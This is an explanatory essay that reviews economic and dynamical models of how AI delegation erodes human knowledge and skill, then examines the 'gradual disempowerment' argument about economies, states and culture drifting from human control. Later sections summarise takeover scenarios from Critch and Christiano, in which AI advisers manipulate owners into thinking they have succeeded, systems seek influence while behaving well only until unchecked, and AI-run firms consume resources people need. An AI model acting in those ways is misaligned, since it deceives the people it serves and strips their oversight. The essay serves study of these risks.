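The welfare office can audit its software to check that it still works, but an audit can't replace what caseworkers used to learn from handling cases and pass on to one another. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models this kind of loss across a whole society. In the model, more accurate AI advice helps everyone who first receives it but can leave later generations worse off than less accurate advice would have.

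The people in the model know how accurate the AI is and weigh its advice correctly against their own information, so they aren't misusing it. When one of them stops learning, the harm falls on people who haven't been born yet, whereas a recruiter who stops checking harms her employer and the applicants.

### Two kinds of knowledge

An investor needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge specific to her context, such as how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money. Each kind is more useful with the other, and people often acquire both at once. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants her own system to work again, but if she posts the solution on a public forum such as Stack Overflow, thousands of others can use it. She gets almost none of that wider benefit, so it hardly affects how hard she works.

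Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI agents will be best at the context-specific part. If an agent tells the investor what to buy, or repairs the programmer's system, she loses her main reason to work the problem out herself and so stops making her small contribution to general knowledge.

### The equations

Each generation lives for one period. Each person makes two guesses, one about a general fact that matters to everybody and one about her own situation. A guess is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The model measures knowledge by its precision, one divided by the variance of the error. A guess with precision $\tau$ is right with probability $G(\tau)=2\Phi(\sqrt{\tau})-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

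| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $X$ | Precision of the general knowledge that a community shares |
| $Y$ | Precision of a person's knowledge of her own situation |
| $e$ | Effort she puts into learning |
| $\tau_A$ | Precision of the AI's advice about her situation |
| $\sigma^2$ | How much situations vary between people |
| $\Sigma^2$ | How much the general facts change each generation |
| $\lambda_I$, $\lambda_G$ | Private and public precision produced by a unit of effort |
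| $I$ | Number of people who pool what they learn |
| $\Delta_G$, $\Delta_X$ | Value of general knowledge alone, and extra value of having both kinds (they add up to 1) |
| $\alpha$ | How steeply the cost of effort rises (always above 1) |

A person's knowledge of her own situation comes from what is typical, from her effort and from the AI:

$$Y=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}+\lambda_I e+\tau_A$$

Her expected payoff is

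$$U=\Delta_G\,G(X)+\Delta_X\,G(X)\,G(Y)-\frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

The payoff has no term for $G(Y)$ alone, because the economists assume that knowledge of one's own situation is useless without general knowledge. Their example is a doctor who observes a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease.

She makes more effort until the gain from a little more equals its cost:

$$\Delta_X\,G(X)\,\lambda_I\,g(Y)=e^{\alpha-1}$$

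Here $g$ is the slope of $G$, which falls as precision rises. Better AI raises $Y$, which lowers $g(Y)$, so she puts in less effort. An increase in general knowledge raises $G(X)$, so she puts in more.

The shared stock then changes from one generation to the next:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}}=\frac{1}{X_t+\lambda_G I e_t}+\Sigma^2$$

The community adds what its members have learned to its stock of knowledge, and then the world changes and makes part of that stock out of date. If people stop learning, old knowledge loses its value as new diseases or financial products appear.

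### Why welfare rises and then falls

A small improvement in the AI has two effects on long-run welfare:

$$\frac{dU}{d\tau_A}=\Delta_X\,G(X)\,g(Y)\;-\;\left[\Delta_G+\Delta_X\,G(Y)\right]\times\left|\frac{dG(X)}{d\tau_A}\right|$$

The first term, the benefit of better advice, shrinks as the AI improves, because advice that is already right 95% of the time has little room to get better. The second term, the damage from a smaller shared stock, grows in importance because $G$ is steepest at low precision, so a community that knows little suffers more from losing some of what it knows.

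Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare has a single peak as the AI's precision varies, if $1/\sigma^2$ is at least $\sqrt{2}-1$ (about 0.41) and a community with general knowledge exists in the long run. The peak can be at zero precision, in which case any AI of this kind does long-run harm. As precision goes to infinity, long-run welfare falls to zero.

Suppose a community has a million people, with $\alpha=1.2$, $\lambda_I=4$, $\lambda_G=1$, $\Sigma^2=0.25$, $\sigma^2=1$, $\Delta_X=1$ and $\Delta_G=0$. These numbers are invented to show the pattern and don't come from the paper. A decision succeeds only if both guesses are right, and welfare is the chance of success minus the cost of effort. If the community starts with plenty of general knowledge, the equations give these long-run results:

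| AI precision ($\tau_A$) | Effort compared with no AI | General guess right | Personal guess right | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.4% | 76.5% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 8.4% | 95.4% | 84.6% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 95.3% | 91.7% | 0.87 |
| 2.6 | 0.04% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.009% | 91.9% | 95.4% | 0.88 |
| 3.5 | 0.0009% | 78.0% | 96.6% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 97.5% | 0 |

The best precision is about 2.6. Above about 3.7, no positive stock of general knowledge can sustain itself.

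The people who decide whether to adopt a better AI won't see this pattern. If the community moves straight from no AI to one with a precision of 3.5, the first generation's welfare is 0.92, higher than any long-run figure in the table, because its members still have all the knowledge earlier generations built up. The decline is also slow. Even if everyone stopped learning at once, people would still get the general guess right 45% of the time after ten generations, and 16% after 100.

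### When knowledge collapses

Welfare can fall gradually, but it can collapse suddenly only if people's effort responds very strongly to the reward for it. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of effort, which here is $\varepsilon=1/(\alpha-1)$. If the reward for a unit of effort falls by 1%, people cut their effort by about $\varepsilon$%.

The critical elasticity is 4. When the stock of general knowledge, $X$, is small, the amount that goes out of date each generation is roughly proportional to $X^2$, while people's effort is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. Halving the stock cuts the loss to a quarter. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls only to 35% of its previous level, so learning overtakes the loss and the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to 18%, and the stock keeps shrinking.

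If the elasticity is below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge keeps some in the long run, although a very accurate AI can leave it with very little. If the elasticity is above 4, the result depends on the AI's precision. Below a threshold $\tau_A^c$, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. The amount it needs rises as the AI becomes more precise. Above the threshold, every community eventually loses all its general knowledge.

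The illustration uses an elasticity of 5, so at the precision that is best for welfare, people make less than a thousandth of the effort they made without AI. A million people can sustain a shared stock of knowledge with so little effort each, but it is hard to imagine a profession behaving this way. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, notes that where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes knowledge without eliminating it.

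Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and don't overlap, and argues that overlapping generations would change the results about stability. In practice, older people teach younger ones, and some people study medicine because it interests them. The equations leave out these reasons to learn, though neither guarantees that a community keeps its knowledge.

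### Pooling knowledge or blurring the advice

Better pooling of human knowledge always raises long-run welfare in the main model. Public forums, professional networks and open archives make each person's discovery useful to more people, which also gives people more reason to learn. But the returns diminish sharply, because for very large communities the collapse threshold grows only with the logarithm of community size, $I$. In the illustration, a community of 1,000 collapses once the AI's precision passes about 1.5, and a community a thousand times larger collapses once it passes 3.7.

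The other remedy is for a regulator to make the AI's recommendations less precise by adding random noise to them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when the elasticity is above 4, the best long-run policy has two phases. The regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves, and then allows it again, up to the precision that maximises welfare. If the community still has enough general knowledge, the regulator can skip the first phase.

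The model ranks policies by average welfare over an endless future, so losses during a moratorium of any finite length don't affect the ranking. The people who live through the moratorium would probably think those losses should count. Doctors who receive deliberately less accurate advice will treat some patients worse today so that future doctors know more. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, calls the remedy politically infeasible and argues for stronger pooling of validated human knowledge instead.

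In the illustration, the damage is easier to reverse than the word "collapse" suggests. Even after 100 generations without learning, a complete ban on AI advice would restore nearly all the lost knowledge within one generation, because a million people would start learning again. But the model assumes that a unit of effort always produces the same amount of knowledge, even when nobody is left to teach it.

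### Does AI itself add to public knowledge?

In the main version of the model, AI never adds to general knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* objects to this and to the fixed division between two kinds of knowledge. An AI that recommends the right drug for a particular patient presumably draws on a lot of general medicine, and the patient can benefit without knowing any medicine herself.

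Acemoglu and colleagues test two ways of relaxing the assumption. In one, better AI also helps people pool what they learn. The stock still falls towards zero at very high AI precision unless pooling improves extremely fast. With an elasticity of 5, each extra unit of precision would have to make pooling at least 12 times as effective.

In the other, AI produces general knowledge by itself, adding $\tau_{syn}$ to the stock each generation. The economists think this is realistic where a machine can check the answer, as in games, algorithm design and formal proofs. They prove that the stock then never reaches zero but still shrinks as the AI's advice improves.

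The proof for this case covers knowledge and effort, but not welfare. Suppose that AI adds 10 units of general precision per generation in the illustration, about one ten-thousandth of what the million people produced without AI. With a perfect adviser, people would stop learning and still get the general guess right 92% of the time. Welfare would be 0.92, higher than the 0.89 at the best precision in the original version. With these numbers, this tiny contribution is enough to reverse the conclusion that a perfect adviser is the worst kind. Other numbers could give a different result, but the main model's most dramatic prediction depends on AI's contribution being exactly zero.

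AI output can also damage the public stock. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems trained on text from earlier systems. The output of these newer systems can lose diversity and accuracy, because rare material disappears first. The severity of the loss depends on how much AI output returns to the training data. Because this harm comes from error, it doesn't support the claim that a faultless system is dangerous.

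### Skill that fades with delegation

Acemoglu and colleagues treat each generation as starting afresh, but a working person also loses skills she stops using. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe this with two equations. Here $H$ is human capability and $D$ is the share of tasks people delegate, both between 0 and 1, and the Greek letters have new meanings:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+\epsilon)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD$$

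$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\gamma(K-H)D(1-D)+\delta D^2(1-D)$$

People's capability grows through practice at rate $\alpha$ and decays through delegation at rate $\beta$. The small constant $\epsilon$ lets people learn even if they start with no capability. People delegate more when the AI's capability $K$ exceeds their own (with sensitivity $\gamma$) and when others delegate (with social pressure $\delta$).

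Suppose $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=\delta=0.5$, and people start with a capability of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks. If $K$ is 0.7, they delegate less and less and move slowly towards full capability. A moderately better AI, with $K$ at 0.9, leads to almost complete dependence. After 10 units of time they delegate about 30% of their tasks and their capability is still 0.80. After 20 they delegate 95% and their capability has fallen to about 0.6, and after 50 it is 0.14.

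Park and colleagues put the critical value of $K$ at about 0.85, based on simulations of 100 people with random variation. Average capability in those simulations was 0.59 at $K=0.85$ and 0.16 at $K=0.90$. The equations alone have no threshold at that value. For any $K$ below 1, both full capability and full dependence are stable, and which one people reach depends on where they start. The researchers call the threshold a hypothesis derived from the model.

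They also describe the loss as practically irreversible, stating that people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 units of time without AI to get back to 0.5. With the values they give, their own equation gives about 92 units. That is still a long time, but it doesn't support their claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

### The same learner on two paths

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, study a similar feedback loop and prove more about where it leads. A learner has skill $\theta$ and delegates a share $p$ of her tasks to an AI with skill $\theta_a$, all between 0 and 1. The loss from a task done with skill $\theta$ is $(1-\theta)^2$. Her skill and her delegation then follow

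$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta)-\Delta p\theta\right]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\kappa p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2-(1-\theta_a)^2\right]$$

where $\Delta$ is how fast unused skill decays and $\kappa$ is how fast she changes her habits. She delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does.

If she always delegated the same share, her skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. Because she adjusts that share, there are two stable outcomes. She either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or delegates everything and loses her skill. A curve separates the starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other, and the area on each side is called a basin of attraction.

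With the paper's default values, $\theta_a=0.5$, $\Delta=2$ and $\kappa=3$, a learner with a skill of 0.4 who begins by delegating 10% of her tasks eventually becomes an expert. If she begins at 30%, she becomes fully dependent. Delegating 30% gives her a lower average loss at first, 0.327 compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. But a learner without AI would keep practising and catch up after about 0.3 units of time. In the long run, the loss of the learner without AI would fall to zero, while the dependent learner's would stay at 0.25.

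Better AI widens the range of starting conditions that lead to dependence. When the AI's skill, $\theta_a$, is 0.5, a learner with the same skill becomes dependent if she delegates more than a third of her tasks. When both have a skill of 0.8, the limit is 11%. Huang and Vishnoi also tried a version in which people learn from the AI's work. The dependent learner then kept some skill, but the model still had two possible outcomes.

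### Does lost skill matter if the AI never fails?

The three models differ on what happens when the AI is perfect. In Huang and Vishnoi's, a dependent learner's long-run loss is $(1-\theta_a)^2$, where $\theta_a$ is the AI's skill. The loss is 0.25 when the AI's skill is 0.5, 0.01 when it is 0.9, and zero when the AI is perfect. A more accurate AI makes more people dependent but reduces each dependent learner's loss. With a perfect AI, nearly everybody loses the skill, but no task is done worse as a result.

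In the economists' main model, an AI adviser does the most harm when it answers every personal question correctly. This happens only because neither the AI nor anyone else maintains general knowledge.

Park and colleagues treat capability itself as the outcome and find that AI failures preserve it. At $K=0.9$, average capability was 0.13 when the AI always worked and 0.35 when it was unavailable a quarter of the time. In a related simulation, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised capability by 92%, from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still low.

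Making the AI less reliable would be a poor way to get this benefit because many more tasks would fail. Suppose capability is the chance that a person succeeds alone. If the AI is unavailable 5% of the time and people have a capability of 0.16, outages cause about 4% of all tasks to fail. If it is unavailable 25% of the time and people have a capability of 0.35, outages cause about 16% to fail. Practice makes more sense as preparation for a rare but long outage. It could also help if people need the skill for something besides the task, such as judging whether a rule is fair or refusing to carry it out, but none of these models includes that.

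### What anyone has measured

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* points out that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the collapse depends. Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters offers a crude hint. His better AI made 40% fewer errors than the weaker one, so checking was worth roughly 40% less, and recruiters spent 38% less time on each application. That suggests an elasticity of about 1, far below 4. But the effort freelancers put into a short task may be a poor guide to how many years people will spend studying medicine.

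Some evidence supports the first step, in which people contribute less to public knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing less activity on Stack Overflow since ChatGPT appeared, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on topics that ChatGPT handles well. These findings fit the model, but they measure activity rather than knowledge, and the public has lost little if many of the questions people no longer post had already been answered.

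Huang and Vishnoi don't claim to have calibrated their model, but they explain how to estimate its parameters from records of which tasks people delegate and how well they do alone. Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate $\beta$ for students, endoscopists, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. They fitted their equation to only one number in each domain, which isn't enough to test it. For students, that number is how far those with GPT-4 scored below a control group, which may mean they learned less rather than forgot. For endoscopists, it is the Polish result, which the later Norwegian trial didn't reproduce.

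Park and colleagues' broadest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation with three parameters. But the test uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and nearly all the data predate ChatGPT. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the fit doesn't establish a cause. The test also covers only gradual decline, because scores fell too little to show whether skill has a tipping point.

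## The gradual disempowerment argument

People who stop doing a job lose practice at it and may also lose the influence they had because somebody needed their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this loss of influence could spread until humanity has no say in its own future. In their scenario, companies, governments and ordinary people hand over one task after another because AI does it better or for less money, and no AI system has to rebel or plot against anyone. The paper came out in January 2025, and a version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) appeared that July in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference.

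### Six claims

The argument consists of six claims about three large systems: the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues call these systems "aligned" to the extent that they give people what they want, which is a lower standard than being just. The right-hand column below is not part of their paper.

| | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees it | Empirical |
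| 2 | People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought | Conceptual, with an empirical claim about how much the implicit part matters |
| 3 | If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want | Forecast |
| 4 | Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do | Forecast |
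| 5 | The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse | Empirical about the past, a forecast about AI |
| 6 | If they drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, which would be an existential catastrophe | Forecast, with a conceptual claim about what counts as a catastrophe |

An existential catastrophe, in this sense, is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, with or without extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) specifies that any survivors must have lost their influence and permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. A country that hands its tax office to AI but could take it back next year is far from meeting that condition.

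The third claim is conditional, and the table does not include the forecast that its condition will be met. The argument depends on AI becoming a better or cheaper substitute for people in nearly all of society's work, including the work of judges and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this separately in each domain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they share an assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. Someone who expects progress to stall could accept all six claims without being very worried.

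### Explicit and implicit alignment

Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering an institution through actions such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing one product over another. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people. A café sells coffee its customers like because they have money to spend, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply the coffee because they want to be paid. The economy largely serves human beings even though none of them is trying to make it do so.

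The implicit kind works even where people can't vote. A dictator who abolishes elections and bans trade unions still needs people to earn taxable income, staff government offices and serve as obedient soldiers, so he has a reason to keep most people fed, schooled and not too angry. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains a good deal of modern government, including universal schooling. They point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed two generations later.

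Some historical cases fit this argument less well. Slave owners in the American South depended on enslaved people's work yet treated them terribly, because enslaved people had almost no way to refuse to work. Pensioners do little paid work, but they do fairly well in many democracies because they vote in large numbers. So being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work, and people whose work nobody needs can still have power by voting.

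Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes count only because human clerks, judges and soldiers carry out the result. This reply is good, but it narrows the claim. It implies that the jobs that matter most for control belong to officials who could refuse an order, and that a society might lose most of its office and factory jobs without losing its democracy.

According to the paper, people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody has been able to measure how much it matters.

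### Wages and household spending

Machines have replaced workers before, but each took over a fairly narrow task, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. A person using a calculator still decides which calculations are worth doing, but AI may come to make that decision as well as do the calculations.

In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. To see how the two are connected, suppose an economy has a total income of 100, and households spend 90% of what they earn from work and 40% of what they receive from capital (shares, property and machines). These rates are invented, but they reproduce the American figure for consumer spending in the first row.

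| Labour's share of income | Spending from wages | Spending from capital income | All household spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| 30% | 27 | 28 | 55 |
| 10% | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Household spending falls by less than half, because owners buy things too. The share of it paid for by wages falls further, from 77% in the first row to 20% in the third, so a company deciding what to make has much less reason to care what workers want. The rest of output, which goes to government and investment, such as new data centres, grows from 30 to 60. The table assumes that all capital income reaches people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, in which case part of that income would not reach people.

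People can be disempowered without becoming poorer. If labour's share of the economy falls from 60% to 10% while the economy grows from 100 to 1,000, total wages rise from 60 to 100. Workers are better off but have much less influence on what the economy produces, which is relative disempowerment. If labour's share falls to 1% instead, total wages drop to 10, and workers have to bid for land, energy and food against vastly richer buyers. That can lead to absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Entertainment might still be almost free, since AI can produce it cheaply, while a house or a hot meal gets harder to afford.

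Rising wages wouldn't show that workers are safe. The paper includes a simplified projection in which wages grow for years, then collapse shortly before AI can do every task. While a few tasks still need people, employers pay those workers well because they are scarce. Once machines can do nearly everything, a worker can't charge much more than a machine costs.

A government could reverse much of the fall in household spending. If labour's share were zero, it could tax all capital income at 50% and give the revenue to people who spend 90% of it. Household spending would then be 65, close to its starting level. But most households would live on payments from a government that no longer relied on taxes from their work.

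### Would the owners stay in control?

A more optimistic answer is that people will own the machines. Even if nobody works, shareholders could live on the profits and tell the companies what to do. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, agree that owners would receive the income, but they worry about inequality. They argue that capital and labour have needed each other until now, because extra hammers are worth little without hands to use them. Robots that can use the hammers would remove this limit, and the share of income going to the robots' owners would rise towards 100%. Inequality would then keep growing, because the most patient investors would accumulate wealth faster than everyone else.

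If capital earns 10% a year, a family with £10,000 in shares can spend £1,000 a year forever. A billionaire who reinvests nine-tenths of his return will have 74 times his original fortune after 50 years. The family is no poorer, but its share of the economy has almost vanished. People still own everything in this example, so it supports the worry about powerful owners, not the worry that nobody is in control.

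Even full automation may not give owners all the income. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) model an economy in which machines eventually do every task, and derive a condition that determines whether all income goes to capital. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, lists several questions that are mixed up in the debate, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out.

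Other critics doubt that ownership would bring control. *Dos Capital*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, lists premises that Trammell and Patel leave implicit. Owners have to make sensible investment decisions when machines outthink them, and others have to respect their property claims indefinitely, however large the claims become. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which anticipates much of the disempowerment argument, describes how the first premise might fail. In his scenario, investors still own shares in profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

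In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge rejects the idea that humanity could stay in charge as a class of wealthy owners. Kulveit and colleagues repeat his example of the English landed aristocracy, who were very powerful before the industrial revolution but then lost that power to entrepreneurs. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, and their wealth was mostly in land. A landowner who had bought railway shares would have done better, and a modern investor with a global fund automatically owns part of each new industry as it is listed. The example shows that old wealth may not be enough to keep power in a fast-growing economy, but it is weaker evidence about people who own the new wealth.

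*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a more hopeful point about AI-run companies with human owners. The profits from automation have to go to someone, and an owner won't naturally let an AI spend the company's assets on its own aims. But she has to notice the spending, and a court has to enforce her rights when she objects, so her ownership depends on the security of the state that protects it.

### Taxes, soldiers and laws

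A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its police and army, and apply its laws. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their people. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, the government loses a reason to invest in its citizens' education and health.

A government's security forces come from the population it rules, so if it treats that population too badly, soldiers may refuse orders or help overthrow it. Autonomous drones could weaken this limit on the government because they have no ties to the population. Accurate surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it begins, much as Chinese authorities seem to have used facial recognition to limit unrest.

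Officials also interpret the law, often with room to be lenient. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, the law could become so complex that nobody could deal with the legal system without an AI to explain it. Citizens would have trouble criticising a decision that neither they nor their representatives understood.

A country under relative disempowerment could be a pleasant place to live. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, so who won would make little difference. Absolute disempowerment also threatens basic freedoms. The state treats human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk, removes humans from government, and stops considering whether people can live decently.

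### Are oil states a fair comparison?

The closest existing case is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues say such governments can become more independent of their citizens. People who pay no tax are less involved in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The paper offers the comparison as an illustration and doesn't test it.

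*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the argument by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has paid for citizens' schools, hospitals and government jobs. Saudi citizens are a better example of relative disempowerment, since many live comfortably but have little say in how the country is run.

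Norway is a counterexample. It has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a strong democracy. It already had firm institutions when it found the oil, and it went on taxing its people's incomes. This suggests that a democracy that becomes rich from AI could keep its institutions, at least if it still depends on its citizens for revenue. Political scientists also disagree about whether, and how far, oil causes autocracy.

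AI looks worse than oil in some ways. Even the richest oil state needs people to guard its palaces and run its offices, and a state with capable AI might not. In other ways AI looks better, or at least different. Unlike an oil field, an AI company may be able to move its profits or its computers abroad. A government funded by such companies would have to accommodate them, so it might become less independent than an oil monarchy but answer to companies instead of voters.

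### Ideas that don't need people

Kulveit and colleagues explain how culture could drift by treating beliefs, customs and works of art as things that compete and spread. Some spread because they help people, like a good recipe, and others by exploiting people, like a chain letter. Both kinds have needed human hosts, which limits the harm they can do. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today.

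An AI system can write, translate and recommend an idea without living by it. If AI systems do most of the spreading of ideas, an idea that is bad for people can outlast the people it harms. Ideas that are easy for machines to process and pass on would also spread more easily than others. Ideas would evolve faster too, since AI can test many more versions of a slogan or a conspiracy theory than human writers could. People would then have less time to learn to resist each one, the way they slowly learned to ignore spam.

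The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1, then took on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another through public text. But it still depended on people, who did most of the spreading because they found Sydney funny or alarming.

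Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and a wider audience than ever, but their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Human culture might flourish in the same way beside a much larger culture that AI systems make and increasingly consume. The comparison describes the outcome better than the cause, because Indigenous cultures were pushed aside by conquest rather than by competition from more appealing cultures. Absolute disempowerment would mean that people no longer understood or benefited from most of the culture around them, or that ideologies hostile to people spread without needing many human followers.

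*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture a more central place than the original paper does. It treats culture as the point where disempowerment begins, because people form their values through culture and use those values to govern the economy and the state. It says that social media algorithms have already demonstrated this process by radicalising politics and shifting elections, but the source it cites is from 2014, too early to cover much of this. A recommendation algorithm also mostly chooses among things that people have made, so it can change which ideas people see without removing people from the process.

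### Why keeping people in charge can be expensive

A company could try to avoid this by having human managers approve every important decision, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to lose to companies that don't. Companies can copy an AI system as soon as someone pays for the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. The system also works all night, and employers pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Expectations add to the pressure, because if students think AI will take over accountancy, fewer of them study it and firms find it harder to hire accountants.

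Andrew Critch told this as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies adopt software that advises managers and soon find that it can do most of the managers' work. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms trade mainly with one another until they form a "production web" that can operate without anything from outside. Customers enjoy cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that the companies are doing harm, and even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

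Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand better reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. That figure was a personal belief, and the stories show how such a process could work but don't establish how likely it is.

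*Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people working alone to lose first to people working with AI assistants, rather than to autonomous AI companies. If these human-AI teams are more productive but their output fits human values less well, important work could start to drift away from those values while every team still has a person in it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how competition could make people dependent on AI. When some companies use AI to make deals faster, others need it to keep up, and people gradually lose the skills to run things themselves. The paper compares this to a country's dependence on its power grid, which it can't switch off without immense harm. Armies face the same pressure, since a force without AI would be no match for one with it.

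The strength of this pressure depends on how much human control disadvantages a company. Suppose two companies start at the same size. If one grows by 12% a year and the other, slowed by its human managers, grows by 8%, the slower one will have a quarter of their combined business after 30 years. If human control reduces its growth by only 0.1 percentage points, it will still have about 49%. In a market where the fastest bidder wins every contract, a small delay could put a company out of business, but many markets aren't like that. Neither the disempowerment paper nor Critch's stories estimate the size of the disadvantage.

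Human control can even be profitable while AI makes expensive mistakes, since a manager who stops a bad deal can save the company more than her salary. But as with the recruiters, checking costs more than it saves once the software is good enough, and this is where reliability matters most clearly to the argument.

A government could remove that disadvantage at home by requiring every company to keep people in charge, just as it requires them all to follow safety rules. The competition would then be between countries. Christiano expects that a state that slows down significantly will fall behind economically and militarily.

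### Systems that do what they were asked

The final stage doesn't depend on mistakes either. Kulveit and colleagues say society can drift even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

In a hypothetical farming town, the council asks its planning system how to raise more revenue. The system correctly recommends replacing farmland with a data centre, which pays more tax and employs hardly anyone. The supermarket's system, set to reduce waste, then stops ordering fresh food that many residents can no longer afford. The local college asks its system which courses lead to jobs, and closes half its courses based on the answer. Every system has done its task well and every owner has a sensible reason to keep using it, but the residents have less work, worse food and fewer ways to train for something else.

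The town's decline is closer to a structural risk than to a collection of specification errors. An engineer could point out that none of the instructions included the residents' welfare, but the council doesn't write the supermarket's instructions, and a supermarket that changed them to protect residents would lose money without bringing back the farm jobs.

Christiano's essay gives error and bad measurement a larger role than Kulveit and colleagues do. He expects AI to be much better at reaching goals that people can measure than at reaching the goals they actually care about. A police force that tries to reduce complaints might suppress them instead. This is a specification error, and it gets worse as the system becomes more capable. He also fears systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only until they no longer have to. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on neither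 problem, so it is closer to the perfect machine concern than his is.

Even so, many of its steps don't require a very accurate machine.

| Step | What AI needs |
|---|---|
| Taking over routine work | A low price and tolerable quality |
| Taking over work where mistakes are costly | Accuracy |
| Shifting taxes from wages to AI profits | A low price, so that companies replace workers |
| Replacing soldiers and police | Reliability, since the government must trust them to obey |
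| Detecting unrest early | Accuracy |
| Spreading ideas | Appeal and a low price; the ideas can be false |
| Making major decisions without review | Accuracy, or a reputation for it |

Whether an AI's low price makes up for its errors depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a clerk handles a case for £40 and gets 2% of cases wrong, while an AI handles it for £1 and gets 6% wrong. If a mistake costs £200, the total cost per case is £44 with the clerk and £13 with the AI, so the AI gets the job despite making more mistakes. If a mistake costs £2,000, the totals are £80 and £121, and the AI would need an error rate below about 4% to replace the clerk.

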